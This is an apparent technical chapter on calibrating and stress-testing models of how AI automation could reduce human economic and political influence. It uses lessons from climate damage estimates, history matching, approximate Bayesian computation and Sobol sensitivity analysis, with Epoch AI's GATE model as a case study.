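The most influential recent estimate came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used regions within countries instead of whole countries, which gave them about ten times as many observations. They projected that average income at mid-century would be 19 percent lower than without further climate change. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* repeated their range of 11 to 29 percent. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors updated its scenarios based on the *Nature* paper.

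In August 2025, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang published a critique, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*. According to the Daily Herald, they removed one country at a time from the data. Only removing Uzbekistan changed the results much. Without it, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 percent for 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent for 2050, according to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

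The dataset showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by nearly 90 percent in 2000, the news agency Fergana reports, but World Bank figures show no such collapse. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for purchasing power, so the series changed abruptly when it switched to a different source in 2000.

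The other criticism concerned the extra observations. Kotz and colleagues had treated different regions as independent, but Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the part of growth their model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. If all 20 regions of a country had the same weather, a correlation that high would mean they provide about as much information as 1.5 independent regions. After correcting for this, Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant and that high-emission and low-emission futures couldn't be distinguished before 2100, whereas the original paper had distinguished them from 2049.

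Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, added controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The table combines figures from the Q&A, from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz's *Retraction Note* (2025).

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century (median) | 18.8% | 17.4% |
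| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damages | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damages compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |
| Probability that high- and low-emission futures diverge by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The revised version had not yet gone through peer review.

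The small change in the median offers limited reassurance. It reflects both the corrected data and new controls, so it doesn't show what correcting Uzbekistan's data alone would have done. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance. But Schötz found that correlations within countries didn't fade in the original model. They were 0.66 for regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.65 for closer ones.

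### Do the models give false precision?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has argued for years that integrated assessment models make guesses look like knowledge. Modellers choose the damage function with little theory or data behind it, then use it to calculate a social cost of carbon to the nearest dollar. Pindyck would rather ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) goes further and calls for rejecting any model calibrated to these estimates.

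Barrage and Nordhaus reply that a simple model can clearly show a trade-off, such as whether to consume now or later, and that models aren't meant to replicate the world. They also see damage estimates as essential for deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions. Other modellers have tried to improve the inputs and report the uncertainty. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* puts the social cost of CO2 at $185 a tonne, with a 90 percent range of $44 to $413, when the US government was using $51. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS June 2023* describes a simulator that lets users switch between damage functions and compare the results.

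The defence works best for moderate warming, where the functions roughly agree. A government that refuses to use any damage estimate still has to decide how much to spend, and that decision implies an estimate. But Pindyck is right about the upper end of the range. Even a wide interval around the social cost of carbon leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions that every function in the model shares, and readers can't see that from the interval.

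### Fat tails

A best guess can also mislead when the worst outcomes are bad enough. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and Roe and Baker's argument about feedback is a reason to expect a long upper tail. Weitzman compared three distributions with the same median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is less than one in a million with a normal distribution, 0.1 percent with a lognormal one and 1.4 percent with a Pareto distribution, which has a **fat** tail, meaning that probabilities fall slowly as warming increases.

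An expected loss is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the sum has no limit. Weitzman based what he called the Dismal Theorem on this idea. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's summary, the theorem makes the value of cutting emissions literally infinite.

Nordhaus answered that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra bit of consumption rises to infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would also give up nearly everything to remove a tiny risk of an asteroid strike. Pindyck similarly objected that any limit on the value of extra consumption makes the expected loss finite, and that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one.

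Weitzman's 2010 paper avoids the infinity by capping warming at 18°C. It calculates the share of consumption people would give up, now and forever, to avoid the climate change that would follow if greenhouse gases settled at 750 parts per million, about 2.7 times their pre-industrial level. It assumes that all the damage arrives 150 years from now. The share is 42 percent with Weitzman's damage function and the lognormal distribution, but about zero with the quadratic function.

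Setting the cap at 12°C lowers the 42 percent figure to 9 percent, and setting it at 24°C raises the figure to 62 percent. Discounting the welfare of future people by 1.5 percent a year and assuming somewhat less aversion to risk lowers the figure to 1 percent. These results support Nordhaus and Pindyck's point that the result depends on what one assumes about the very worst cases, but they also support Weitzman's more modest claim that an analysis that ignores those cases isn't robust.

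In the running model, nobody can lose more than 100 percent of their influence, so the expected loss is always finite. But the dispute would return as soon as someone had to say how much worse a total loss is than a 90 percent loss.

### What carries over to the couplings

An analyst estimating a coupling can present it the way Barrage and Nordhaus present their coefficient. For the link from the economy to politics, the analyst would give separate figures for lobbying, campaign money and the government's dependence on taxes from wages, then add an explicit allowance for channels nobody has studied. The analyst would also state the range of automation over which the estimate applies.

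Weitzman's exercise is worth copying too. The analyst could guess how much political influence people would keep if wages fell to zero, draw a curve through that guess and today's data, and then change the guess to see how far the middle of the curve moves. The middle matters most because a society would reach it before wages fell to zero.

The Kotz affair suggests two simple checks: dropping one country at a time, and not counting regions under the same government as independent cases. Publishing data and code also matters, because Schötz was able to rerun the original analysis with the original files, although the problems still took more than a year to come out.

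Climate damage functions estimate economic losses from temperature, which thermometers measure the same way everywhere. The comparison fails for AI because it has no accepted equivalent of temperature. An analyst could use the share of tasks AI can do, spending on AI or the computing power in use, and the choice affects the shape of the curve. For example, if political influence fell by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power, the curve would be a straight line with computing power on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale it would drop steeply and then flatten. Human influence also has no settled unit, whereas economists can measure output in dollars.

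Climate economists also have well over a hundred countries to compare, from very cold to very hot. Countries differ in their use of AI, but none is anywhere near full automation.

The same proportional error can also have a much larger effect in the running model than in DICE. In DICE, the allowance for omissions raises the damage at 3°C by about a fifth, from 2.6 to 3.1 percent of output. Suppose an analyst sets all six links in the running model to a strength of 0.4, with a direct pressure of 8 percent. Adding the same proportional allowance to each link raises its strength to about 0.48, and the final loss rises from 40 percent to 100 percent.

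## Ruling out parameter values by comparing simulations with evidence

The running example has only three short equations, but a realistic model of AI and society might simulate millions of people, firms and officials who react to one another. Economists call this an **agent-based model**. Analysts can't measure most of its parameters directly, but they can run the model with many different values and discard those that produce results that conflict with the evidence.

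The usual way to fit a model uses its **likelihood**, the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. The likelihood of the running model is simple because the equations predict a loss and the analyst only has to add a bell curve for measurement error. A simulation with random events gives a different result on every run, so its likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the data. If 1,000 voters decide once a year whether to protest, ten years contain 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the number of possible histories has more than 3,000 digits. Agent-based models are built to study people who influence one another, so the analyst can't simplify the calculation by treating each voter separately. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019), the likelihood is intractable for most simulation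 models, particularly large models of whole economies.

### History matching

**History matching** avoids the likelihood. It starts with a wide range of parameter values and removes those that can't plausibly reproduce the evidence:

1. Run the simulation at a manageable number of settings spread across the whole range.
2. Use the results to build an **emulator**, a fast statistical stand-in that predicts the simulation's output at settings nobody has run and gives an error for each prediction.
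3. Use the emulator to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of settings.
4. Discard every setting with an implausibility above 3.
5. Run the simulation again at some of the remaining settings, build a better emulator and repeat.

An emulator usually combines a simple regression curve with a Gaussian process, which pulls the curve towards the simulation's results and makes predictions less certain further from the parameter values already simulated. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) reports emulators between 100 and 10 billion times faster than the simulation.

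The implausibility of a setting is

I = |observed − predicted| / √(emulator variance + discrepancy variance + observation variance)

The **model discrepancy** is the gap between the model and reality that remains even at the best parameter values. If the simulation is random, the analyst adds a fourth variance for the differences between runs. The cut-off of 3 doesn't require a bell curve, since any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. History matching needs only a mean and a variance for each source of error, whereas full Bayesian calibration needs complete probability distributions (*Feature calibration for computer models*, 2023).

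Suppose that all six links in the running model have the same strength g, and that the measured amplification factor is 1.25, with a standard error of 0.05. The model predicts a factor of 1/(1 − 2g). This formula is short enough to compute directly, but suppose the model took days to run and we used an emulator with an error of 0.02. The table shows which values of g are not ruled out for different discrepancies. All the numbers are illustrative, and the direct pressure is 8 percent.

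| Discrepancy (standard deviation) | Largest g that survives | Final loss at that g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 58% |

At g = 0.3, for instance, the predicted factor is 2.5, which is 1.25 too high. The implausibility is 11 with a discrepancy of 0.1 and 2.5 with a discrepancy of 0.5, so g = 0.3 is ruled out only with the smaller discrepancy.

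The measurement is the same in every row, so the conclusion depends on how much structural error the analyst allows for. Since nobody can lose more than 100 percent, the amplification factor can't exceed 12.5 here, and a discrepancy of about 3.75 would rule out no value of g, not even the runaway ones. Only the first row rules out g = 0, so an analyst who allows for even a small discrepancy can't be sure that the domains affect one another at all.

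Repeating the procedure reduces only the emulator's error. Suppose this error is 0.3 at first and the discrepancy is 0.1. After the first wave (round), values of g up to 0.27 would remain. New runs within that range could reduce the error to 0.02, and after the second wave, values up to 0.19 would remain. More runs can't reduce the discrepancy, because they show how the model behaves, not how it differs from society.

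### Where the discrepancy comes from

Estimating the discrepancy from the same data as the parameters can be misleading, because different combinations of the two can fit the data equally well. Suppose the model omits a backlash that raises society's recovery rate by 30 percent. The true amplification factor is then 1/(1.3 − 2g), which is 1.25 when g is 0.25. The model predicts 1.25 when g is 0.1. A measurement of 1.25 therefore fits both a weakly linked society that the model describes perfectly and a more strongly linked society for which the model's prediction is too high by 0.75. The difference would matter if the backlash later faded, because the factor in the more strongly linked society would rise to 2.

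A well-known framework by the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan estimates the parameters and the discrepancy together. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020) notes that the two are confounded, as in this example, and that history matching usually relies on experts to specify the discrepancy instead. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions much more easily than its parameter estimates.

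Ignoring the discrepancy between model and reality is worse, because collecting more data then makes the analyst surer of a wrong value. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2014), a set of lecture slides, fits a deliberately simple but wrong model to 91 observations. One parameter has a true value of 10, but its estimate falls between 10.57 and 12.77, depending on the range of the observations, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.11 to 0.19.

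For the couplings, an analyst could build several versions of the model, say with a backlash, with a fourth domain for the military, or with links that change over time. The differences between their predictions would give a rough estimate of the discrepancy, though it would only cover omissions that somebody has thought of. With the gap of 0.75 in the backlash example, a discrepancy of 0.1 would wrongly rule out the true g of 0.25, while one of 0.5 would keep it.

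### HIV in Uganda

*Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) applies history matching to a simulation of sexual partnerships and HIV transmission in rural Uganda. Such models are often fitted much less carefully. In one review that the paper cites, only 18 percent of 115 HIV models were formally calibrated, and some of the team had fitted the Uganda model by eye in an earlier study.

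The simulation had 22 uncertain inputs, such as the share of men with many partners, and had to match 18 outputs, including HIV prevalence among men and women in 1992, 2001 and 2007. One run took between ten minutes and three hours. In the first wave, the researchers ran the simulation 100 times at each of 220 settings. They could build reliable emulators for only 16 of the 18 outputs, so they left the other two for later waves. They could do this because failing to match one output is enough to rule a setting out. Screening settings with the emulators took less than five minutes on a cluster of 240 computers, and they estimate that using the simulation itself would have taken about 1,000 years.

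After nine waves, the surviving region was about one hundred-billionth of the original space, and 65 percent of new runs from it matched all 18 outputs. Within this region, the share of men in the high-activity group and the rate at which that group found new partners could each be large or small, but they could not both be large, because the simulation then produced too many partnerships in 2008.

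The researchers set the discrepancy variance at 10 percent of the variance in the simulation's output, and later capped it at three times the observation uncertainty. They describe these choices as illustrative and recommend asking experts. They also advise starting with the largest believable errors, because the analyst can't recover settings discarded in an early wave without starting again.

In *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (2016), the same group also emulated how the randomness of the simulation varies between settings. This took 70 percent of the time that an earlier version of the method took, and needed 43 percent fewer runs.

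### Approximate Bayesian computation

History matching leaves a set of surviving values without saying which of them are more probable. **Approximate Bayesian computation** (ABC) produces an approximate posterior distribution. In its simplest form, the analyst

1. draws parameter values from the prior,
2. runs the simulation with them,
3. reduces the output to a few summary statistics, such as the average labour share and its trend,
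4. measures how far these are from the same statistics in the real data, and
5. keeps the parameter values if the distance is below a chosen tolerance.

Here is what happens in the running model if the prior makes every g between 0 and 0.5 equally likely and the observed amplification factor is again 1.25:

| Tolerance | Values of g kept | Share of runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.17 | 33% |
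| 0.05 | 0.083 to 0.115 | 6.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.097 to 0.103 | 1.3% |

A smaller tolerance gives a better approximation but discards more runs. Collecting 1,000 values of g at a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 78,000 runs, which would take one computer about nine years at an hour per run. The last row looks more precise than it should because this example ignores measurement error. A proper analysis would add a random error to each simulated result before comparing it with the data.

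Choosing good summary statistics is hard. Using too few loses information. In the earlier example with two domains, couplings of 0.8 and 0.2 produced the same final economic loss as two couplings of 0.4, so ABC couldn't distinguish the two pairs without a political statistic. But each extra statistic makes a close match rarer. If 6.4 percent of runs match each of five unrelated statistics, only about one run in a million matches all five. More advanced versions of ABC waste fewer runs by searching near parameter values that have already produced close matches, but they still work poorly with many statistics.

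Newer methods use neural networks. In **neural posterior estimation**, the analyst trains a network on many pairs of parameter values and simulated data. Given a new dataset, the trained network returns a probability distribution for the parameters. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each answer is almost instant. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) applies this and a related method to economic simulations. The networks can take in entire time series, so the analyst no longer has to choose summary statistics by hand.

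A network learns only from the simulation that trained it, so it can become inaccurate when conditions change. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) tested four ways of adapting a trained network to a related task with a limited number of new runs. Reusing the network sometimes reduced the computation needed, but none of the four was consistently the most accurate. All four need a simulator of the new conditions. An analyst could write one for a fully automated society, but the network's estimates would then only reflect that simulator's assumptions.

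### Several weak patterns at once

Ecologists often have no single good dataset, but know many rough facts about the system they study. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes how to use such facts to design and test simulations. In **pattern-oriented calibration**, the model must reproduce several patterns at different scales with the same parameter values. Even if each pattern is so weak that many values fit it, few may fit them all.

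A model of AI and society could start with patterns like these, once the analyst has confirmed that each holds in the country being modelled:

| Pattern | Scale | What the simulation should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | National economy, decades | It stays between about 55 and 65 percent while machines take over many tasks |
| Trust in government | Individuals, years | It falls more among people who lose their jobs than among their neighbours |
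| Voting | Local areas, a few elections | Areas that lose factory jobs shift by a point or two, not by ten |
| Policy responsiveness | National government, decades | Policy follows the wealthy more often when they and middle earners disagree |

In the running model, two vague patterns can narrow the range of g much more together than either can alone. Suppose that after past shocks to a single domain, the average loss across all three domains took 10 to 20 years to halve, while the gap between the domain that was hit and the other two took only 2 to 4 years. In the model with equal links, the average loss shrinks at the rate r − 2k and the gap at the rate r + k. Either pattern alone allows any g from 0 to nearly 0.5, because the recovery rate r can be adjusted to fit. Together they limit g to between 0.25 and 0.43. These halving times are illustrative, and the range still covers amplification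 factors from 2 to 7, but narrowing it this far took no precise measurements.

The analyst should choose the patterns before running the model, since it is easy to drop one afterwards that the model fails to reproduce. Patterns with a common cause also shouldn't count as separate evidence. If a recession lowers both trust and the labour share, a model that simulates the recession correctly may reproduce both declines even if its link between trust and the labour share is wrong.

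### What each method returns when the model is wrong

Suppose g is really 0.1 but society recovers 50 percent faster than the analyst assumes. The observed amplification factor is then 1/(1.5 − 0.2), or 0.77. The analyst's model produces a factor below 1 only if some links are negative, so no g of 0 or more fits.

If the analyst allows for no discrepancy between the model and reality, history matching discards every value, which usefully shows that the model is faulty. With a discrepancy of 0.1, it keeps values from 0 to 0.05 and wrongly excludes the true value. With 0.2, it keeps every value up to 0.14, including the true one. A discrepancy is therefore most misleading when it is too small to account for the model's error but large enough to hide the error by letting some values survive.

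ABC with a small tolerance also keeps no runs. But analysts often set the tolerance by keeping the closest 1 percent of runs, however poorly they fit. Here, that leaves values of g between 0 and 0.005, a range so narrow that it looks like precise evidence that the domains are hardly linked. Rerunning the model with these values shows that none of them fit, since they all predict a factor of about 1 instead of 0.77.

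More complicated models can fail in less predictable ways. In *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), Kelly, Warne and colleagues fitted a model that allows correlation between neighbouring observations to data with changing volatility but no correlation, so the sensible estimate for the correlation parameter was zero. ABC and neural posterior estimation both settled around zero. But a method that assumes bell-shaped summary statistics produced several peaks away from zero, and a neural network trained to estimate the likelihood pushed the parameter to the edge of its allowed range. Kelly and colleagues say it is hard to predict how the neural methods will behave when the model is wrong. Good performance on held-out simulations doesn't help, because those come from the same wrong model.

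ABC did better here, but it isn't always reliable either. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (2017) proves that when the model is wrong, under certain conditions the simple version converges on the value that comes closest to matching the data, but its intervals don't contain that value as often as they should. A popular refinement, which adjusts the accepted values by regression, converges on a different value. An analyst can therefore test the model by running both versions, since a large disagreement between them suggests that the model is wrong.

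When a model fails, pattern-oriented calibration is helpful because it identifies the patterns that the model can't reproduce. If a simulation matches the labour share and voting but never the fall in trust, the modeller knows to look at the equations for culture. However, if the patterns are weak, a wrong model may reproduce all of them.

### Parameters that the past never tested

A good match with the past doesn't guarantee a good forecast, even when the model is right. *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (Carter, Ballester and colleagues, 2006) demonstrated this with an imaginary oil field. According to Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, Carter treated a computer model as a perfect description of the field, generated three years of data from it, and then calibrated the same model to those data. Many sets of parameters matched the three years, and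 the calibrated model predicted later years badly. Tiny flaws in the model or the data made the predictions far worse.

Part of the remedy is to keep every set of parameters that fits. Andrianakis and colleagues advise running the model across the whole surviving region, rather than reporting a single best estimate, to show how far the forecasts disagree. But even after nine waves, the final distributions for nine of their 22 inputs were still flat across the permitted range, so the data provided no information about those inputs.

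A societal model would have the same problem with its most important parameters. In the earlier tax example, a government has a financial reason to keep its citizens cooperative until taxes on wages no longer cover the cost of doing so. A parameter for how much political influence people lose after that point has no effect on any simulated year before it. History matching would leave the parameter's full starting range, ABC would return the prior, and no pattern would rule out any value. Similarly, the three curves for g agreed when machines did 0 and 10 percent of the work, so data from those two points would rule out none of them, although only two ever cross the critical value.

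An analyst should therefore compare each parameter's starting range with the range that survives, and report which parameters the evidence didn't narrow. If one of those parameters had a narrow starting range, the forecast will look as if the data supported it.

A discrepancy estimated from the past has the same weakness, because the model may be wrong in new ways once conditions change. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan concluded that successful extrapolation requires accurate prior information about both the parameters and the discrepancy. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) also stresses that reliable extrapolation needs meaningful information about the discrepancy. For full automation, someone therefore has to judge how wrong the model will be in a society that nobody has observed.

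## Finding which assumptions drive the result

Many parameters still have wide ranges after researchers rule out values that conflict with the evidence, and nobody can study them all. Sensitivity analysis shows how much each parameter contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The simplest method changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best-guess values. This is quick but can miss the main danger in the running model.

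Suppose each of the six links lies between 0.2 and 0.6, with a best guess of 0.4 (illustrative numbers). The loop gain L is 0.61 with all six links at the best guess and 1.51 with all six at 0.6, which is high enough for feedback to sustain itself. An analyst who raises only one link at a time would conclude that feedback can't sustain itself, because raising any single link to 0.6 brings L only to 0.72.

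The method fails because every term in L multiplies two or three links. In the two-domain model with pressure on the economy alone, the economic loss depends only on the product g_EP·g_PE. If the best guess for both links is zero, changing only one of them has no effect on the economic loss, so both appear irrelevant.

The problem gets worse with more parameters. Settings that differ from the best guess in only one parameter all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box of possible values. With six parameters, the ball fills 8 percent of the box, and with 15, about 0.001 percent. The runaways are outside the ball, in a corner of the box where many links are strong at once. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) report in *Sensitivity auditing* that most sensitivity analyses in economic evaluations of nutrition and public health still vary one factor at a time.

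### Sobol indices and Morris screening

A global method varies all the parameters together. The best known, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the result Y among the parameters. Each parameter X_i gets two scores:

first-order index: S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

total index: T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all parameters except X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average result when X_i is fixed and everything else varies. The **first-order index** is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of X_i and nothing else. The **total index** is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned everything except X_i. A total index well above the first-order index means that X_i affects the result largely through its interactions with other parameters.

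Suppose g_PE is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, and g_EP any value from 0 to 1. For their product L, each link has a first-order index of 0.43 and a total index of 0.57. If even the signs are unknown, and both links range from −1 to 1, the first-order indices are zero and the total indices are 1. Learning one link then doesn't change the odds that L is positive, because the other link is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

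A common way of estimating the indices has three steps:

1. Draw two tables of random settings, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the k parameters.
2. For each parameter, copy B and replace that parameter's column with the one from A. Call the copy C.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.

Each row of C differs from the same row of B in only one parameter, so the total index is roughly Σ(y_C − y_B)²/Σ(y_A − y_B)², where y is the result for each row. C shares only that parameter with A, so the correlation between their results gives the first-order index.

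There are k + 2 tables, so the method takes N(k + 2) runs. With 15 parameters and N = 1,024, that is 17,408 runs, or about two years on one computer if each run takes an hour. A simulation with random events needs even more. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) averages several runs at each setting so that chance differences aren't mistaken for sensitivity. The analyst can use an emulator instead of the full simulation, but must then check that it is accurate in the corners of the parameter space. A first-order index larger than the total index is a warning sign of too few runs. This is impossible in theory, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that it can happen with the usual estimates.

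**Morris screening** is a cheaper first pass, useful for a model with hundreds of parameters, such as the epidemic simulation CovidSim. It also changes one parameter at a time, but from many different starting points:

1. Start at a random setting and run the model.
2. Change one parameter by a fixed step, run the model again and divide the change in the result by the step. This is an elementary effect.
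3. Keep that change, move on to the next parameter and continue until every parameter has changed once.
4. Repeat from other random starting points.

Ten such paths with 15 parameters take 10 × 16 = 160 runs. The analyst then calculates the average size of each parameter's effects, ignoring their signs, and the standard deviation of those effects. A small average size suggests that the parameter hardly matters. A large standard deviation means that its effect depends on the other parameters or on its own starting value. Ignoring the signs when averaging keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling. For example, when both links range from −1 to 1, the elementary effect of g_EP on L is g_PE, which averages zero with its sign and 0.5 without it.

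Morris screening is best for finding the parameters that don't matter, so that the computationally intensive Sobol analysis can leave them out. It doesn't show what share of the variance each parameter explains.

### What goes wrong near the threshold

In the two-domain model with pressure on the economy alone, the amplification factor is 1/(1 − L). A small percentage change in L changes the factor by L/(1 − L) times as much:

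| L | Amplification factor | Response to a 1% change in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | about 4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 9% |

An analyst who measured this sensitivity at L = 0.5 would understate it ninefold for a society at L = 0.9.

Sobol indices have a more basic problem: they are shares of the variance, so they are undefined when the variance is infinite. This happens whenever the prior gives positive probability density at L = 1. For example, if L is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the factor exceeds 100 with a probability of 1 percent and 1,000 with a probability of 0.1 percent. Each tenfold increase in the factor is ten times rarer but makes its square a hundred times larger, so the variance has no finite value. Software will still print numbers, because any finite sample has a finite variance, but one or two extreme runs largely determine them, and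 a new sample can produce a different ranking.

The simplest remedy is to analyse a bounded outcome, such as the final loss capped at 100 percent, or a yes-no outcome, such as whether L reaches 1. With g_PE between 0 and 2 and g_EP between 0 and 1, L reaches 1 in 15 percent of cases. Each link then has a first-order index of 0.26 and a total index of 0.74. Interaction accounts for 49 percent of the variance in this yes-no outcome, compared with 14 percent of the variance in L itself, because a runaway requires both links to be fairly strong.

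**Regional sensitivity analysis** sorts the runs into two groups by outcome and compares each parameter's values between them. In this example, every runaway case has a g_PE above 1, while 59 percent of the stable cases have one below 1. The result is easy to explain and shows which values matter. But because the method compares parameters separately, it can miss pure interactions. For example, if both links range from −1 to 1 and the runs are sorted by whether L is positive, each link has the same distribution in both groups.

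Distribution-based measures compare the whole distribution of results before and after fixing a parameter, usually by measuring the area between the two distribution curves. They work even if the results don't have a finite variance, and putting the results on a logarithmic scale doesn't change how the parameters rank. But estimating the curves accurately can take many model runs.

### Every index depends on the ranges

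If the analyst narrows the range of g_EP from 0–1 to 0.4–0.6, its first-order index for L falls from 0.43 to 0.04 and that of g_PE rises to 0.95, even though nothing about society has changed. A parameter that the modeller fixes at one value gets an index of zero, however doubtful that value is. The choice of ranges therefore affects the indices, just as it determined the share of crises in Chen's 2,000 draws.

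People with an interest in the result can exploit this. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that modellers can understate uncertainty to make a prediction look precise, or exaggerate it to defeat a regulator's assessment. The analyst should therefore give a reason for each range and repeat the analysis with other defensible ranges.

The standard formulas also assume that the parameters are independent, so it is better to work with r and the six spillovers k than with the couplings, as with the questions for experts.

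### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review, economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government, concluded that strong early action on climate change would cost much less than the damage it prevented. Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, identified the review's crucial parameter as the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because it lies in the future. Stern set it at 0.1 percent a year, so welfare a century from now counts about 90 percent as much as welfare today. At 1.5 percent a year, it would count 23 percent as much. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) objected that a rate near zero discriminates against people alive now.

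Stern did a sensitivity analysis after critics had contested the results. Saltelli and D'Hombres criticised that analysis in 2010, and Lo Piano and colleagues, who include Saltelli, describe it as weak by the standards of sensitivity auditing, a seven-rule checklist. One rule is to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. The checklist also covers hidden assumptions, transparency and whose interests a model leaves out.

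The timing is a fair criticism, because someone defending a published conclusion has a reason to choose ranges that protect it. But a better, earlier analysis wouldn't have settled the dispute. It could have shown how much the conclusion depended on the rate, but no data can show how much future people's welfare should count. Drawing the rate at random along with the physical parameters would also have mixed a moral disagreement with ignorance about the climate. It is clearer to run the whole analysis separately for each rate. A similar question in the running model is whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI counts as a loss at all.

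### What drives Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. These are four of the most uncertain:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 |
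| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Maximum gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 100 million-fold |

The FLOP gap fraction determines when AI starts gaining new tasks as training runs grow from the largest at the start of 2025 to the one that would automate everything. With a fraction of 0.55, AI gains no new tasks over the first 45 percent of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and then gains them steadily over the remaining 55 percent.

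The paper says that the FLOP gap mainly governs the speed of automation, which the paper's formula lets us partly check. The starting run used 5 × 10^25 operations, 10.8 factors of ten below the default training requirement. The gap fraction is 45 percent, so new automation begins 4.9 factors of ten above the starting run. This leaves out the extra computation AI can use when it runs, which shifts every case equally. Varying only the gap fraction puts the starting point between 2.2 and 6.5 factors of ten, and varying only the training requirement puts it between 3.3 and 6.9. Varying both widens the range to between 1.5 and 9.2, because the formula multiplies them.

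If all values in these ranges are equally likely, with the requirement on a logarithmic scale, the first-order index for the start of new automation is 0.65 for the gap fraction and 0.32 for the requirement. For the computation needed to finish automation, the index is 0 for the gap fraction and 1 for the requirement. The dominant parameter therefore depends on the outcome being measured, even within one formula. This calculation leaves out investment and bottlenecks, which also affect economic growth in GATE.

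In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that at their model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They then added three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passed 30 percent around full automation. Growth also usually remained very fast even with stronger bottlenecks between tasks. They conclude that the predictions are less sensitive to key parameters than they had believed.

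The comparisons show that these brakes are weak in GATE, but they test only a few combinations of the model's more than forty settings. With the default settings, the model also puts AI investment at 24 percent of world output, or $25 trillion, in 2025 and predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely to be correct, and they can't fully explain the gap between investment in the model and actual investment. If every scenario leaves out the cause of that gap, agreement among the scenarios is weak evidence about the real economy.

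Since the 2025 paper, Epoch AI has revised its interpretation more than its numbers. Its online documentation keeps the paper's main defaults for computation, automation and hardware, and uses 0.55 for the gap fraction, for which the paper gives both 0.55 and 0.52. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

The paper encourages others to run systematic sensitivity tests. They will have to check for failed runs, because Epoch AI warns that the numerical solver becomes unreliable for some parameter ranges. A Sobol analysis would sample those ranges too, and a solver error could look like a strong interaction between parameters. An analyst could also include the three brakes and the running model's fading backlash as on/off parameters, which would show how much each structural choice matters.

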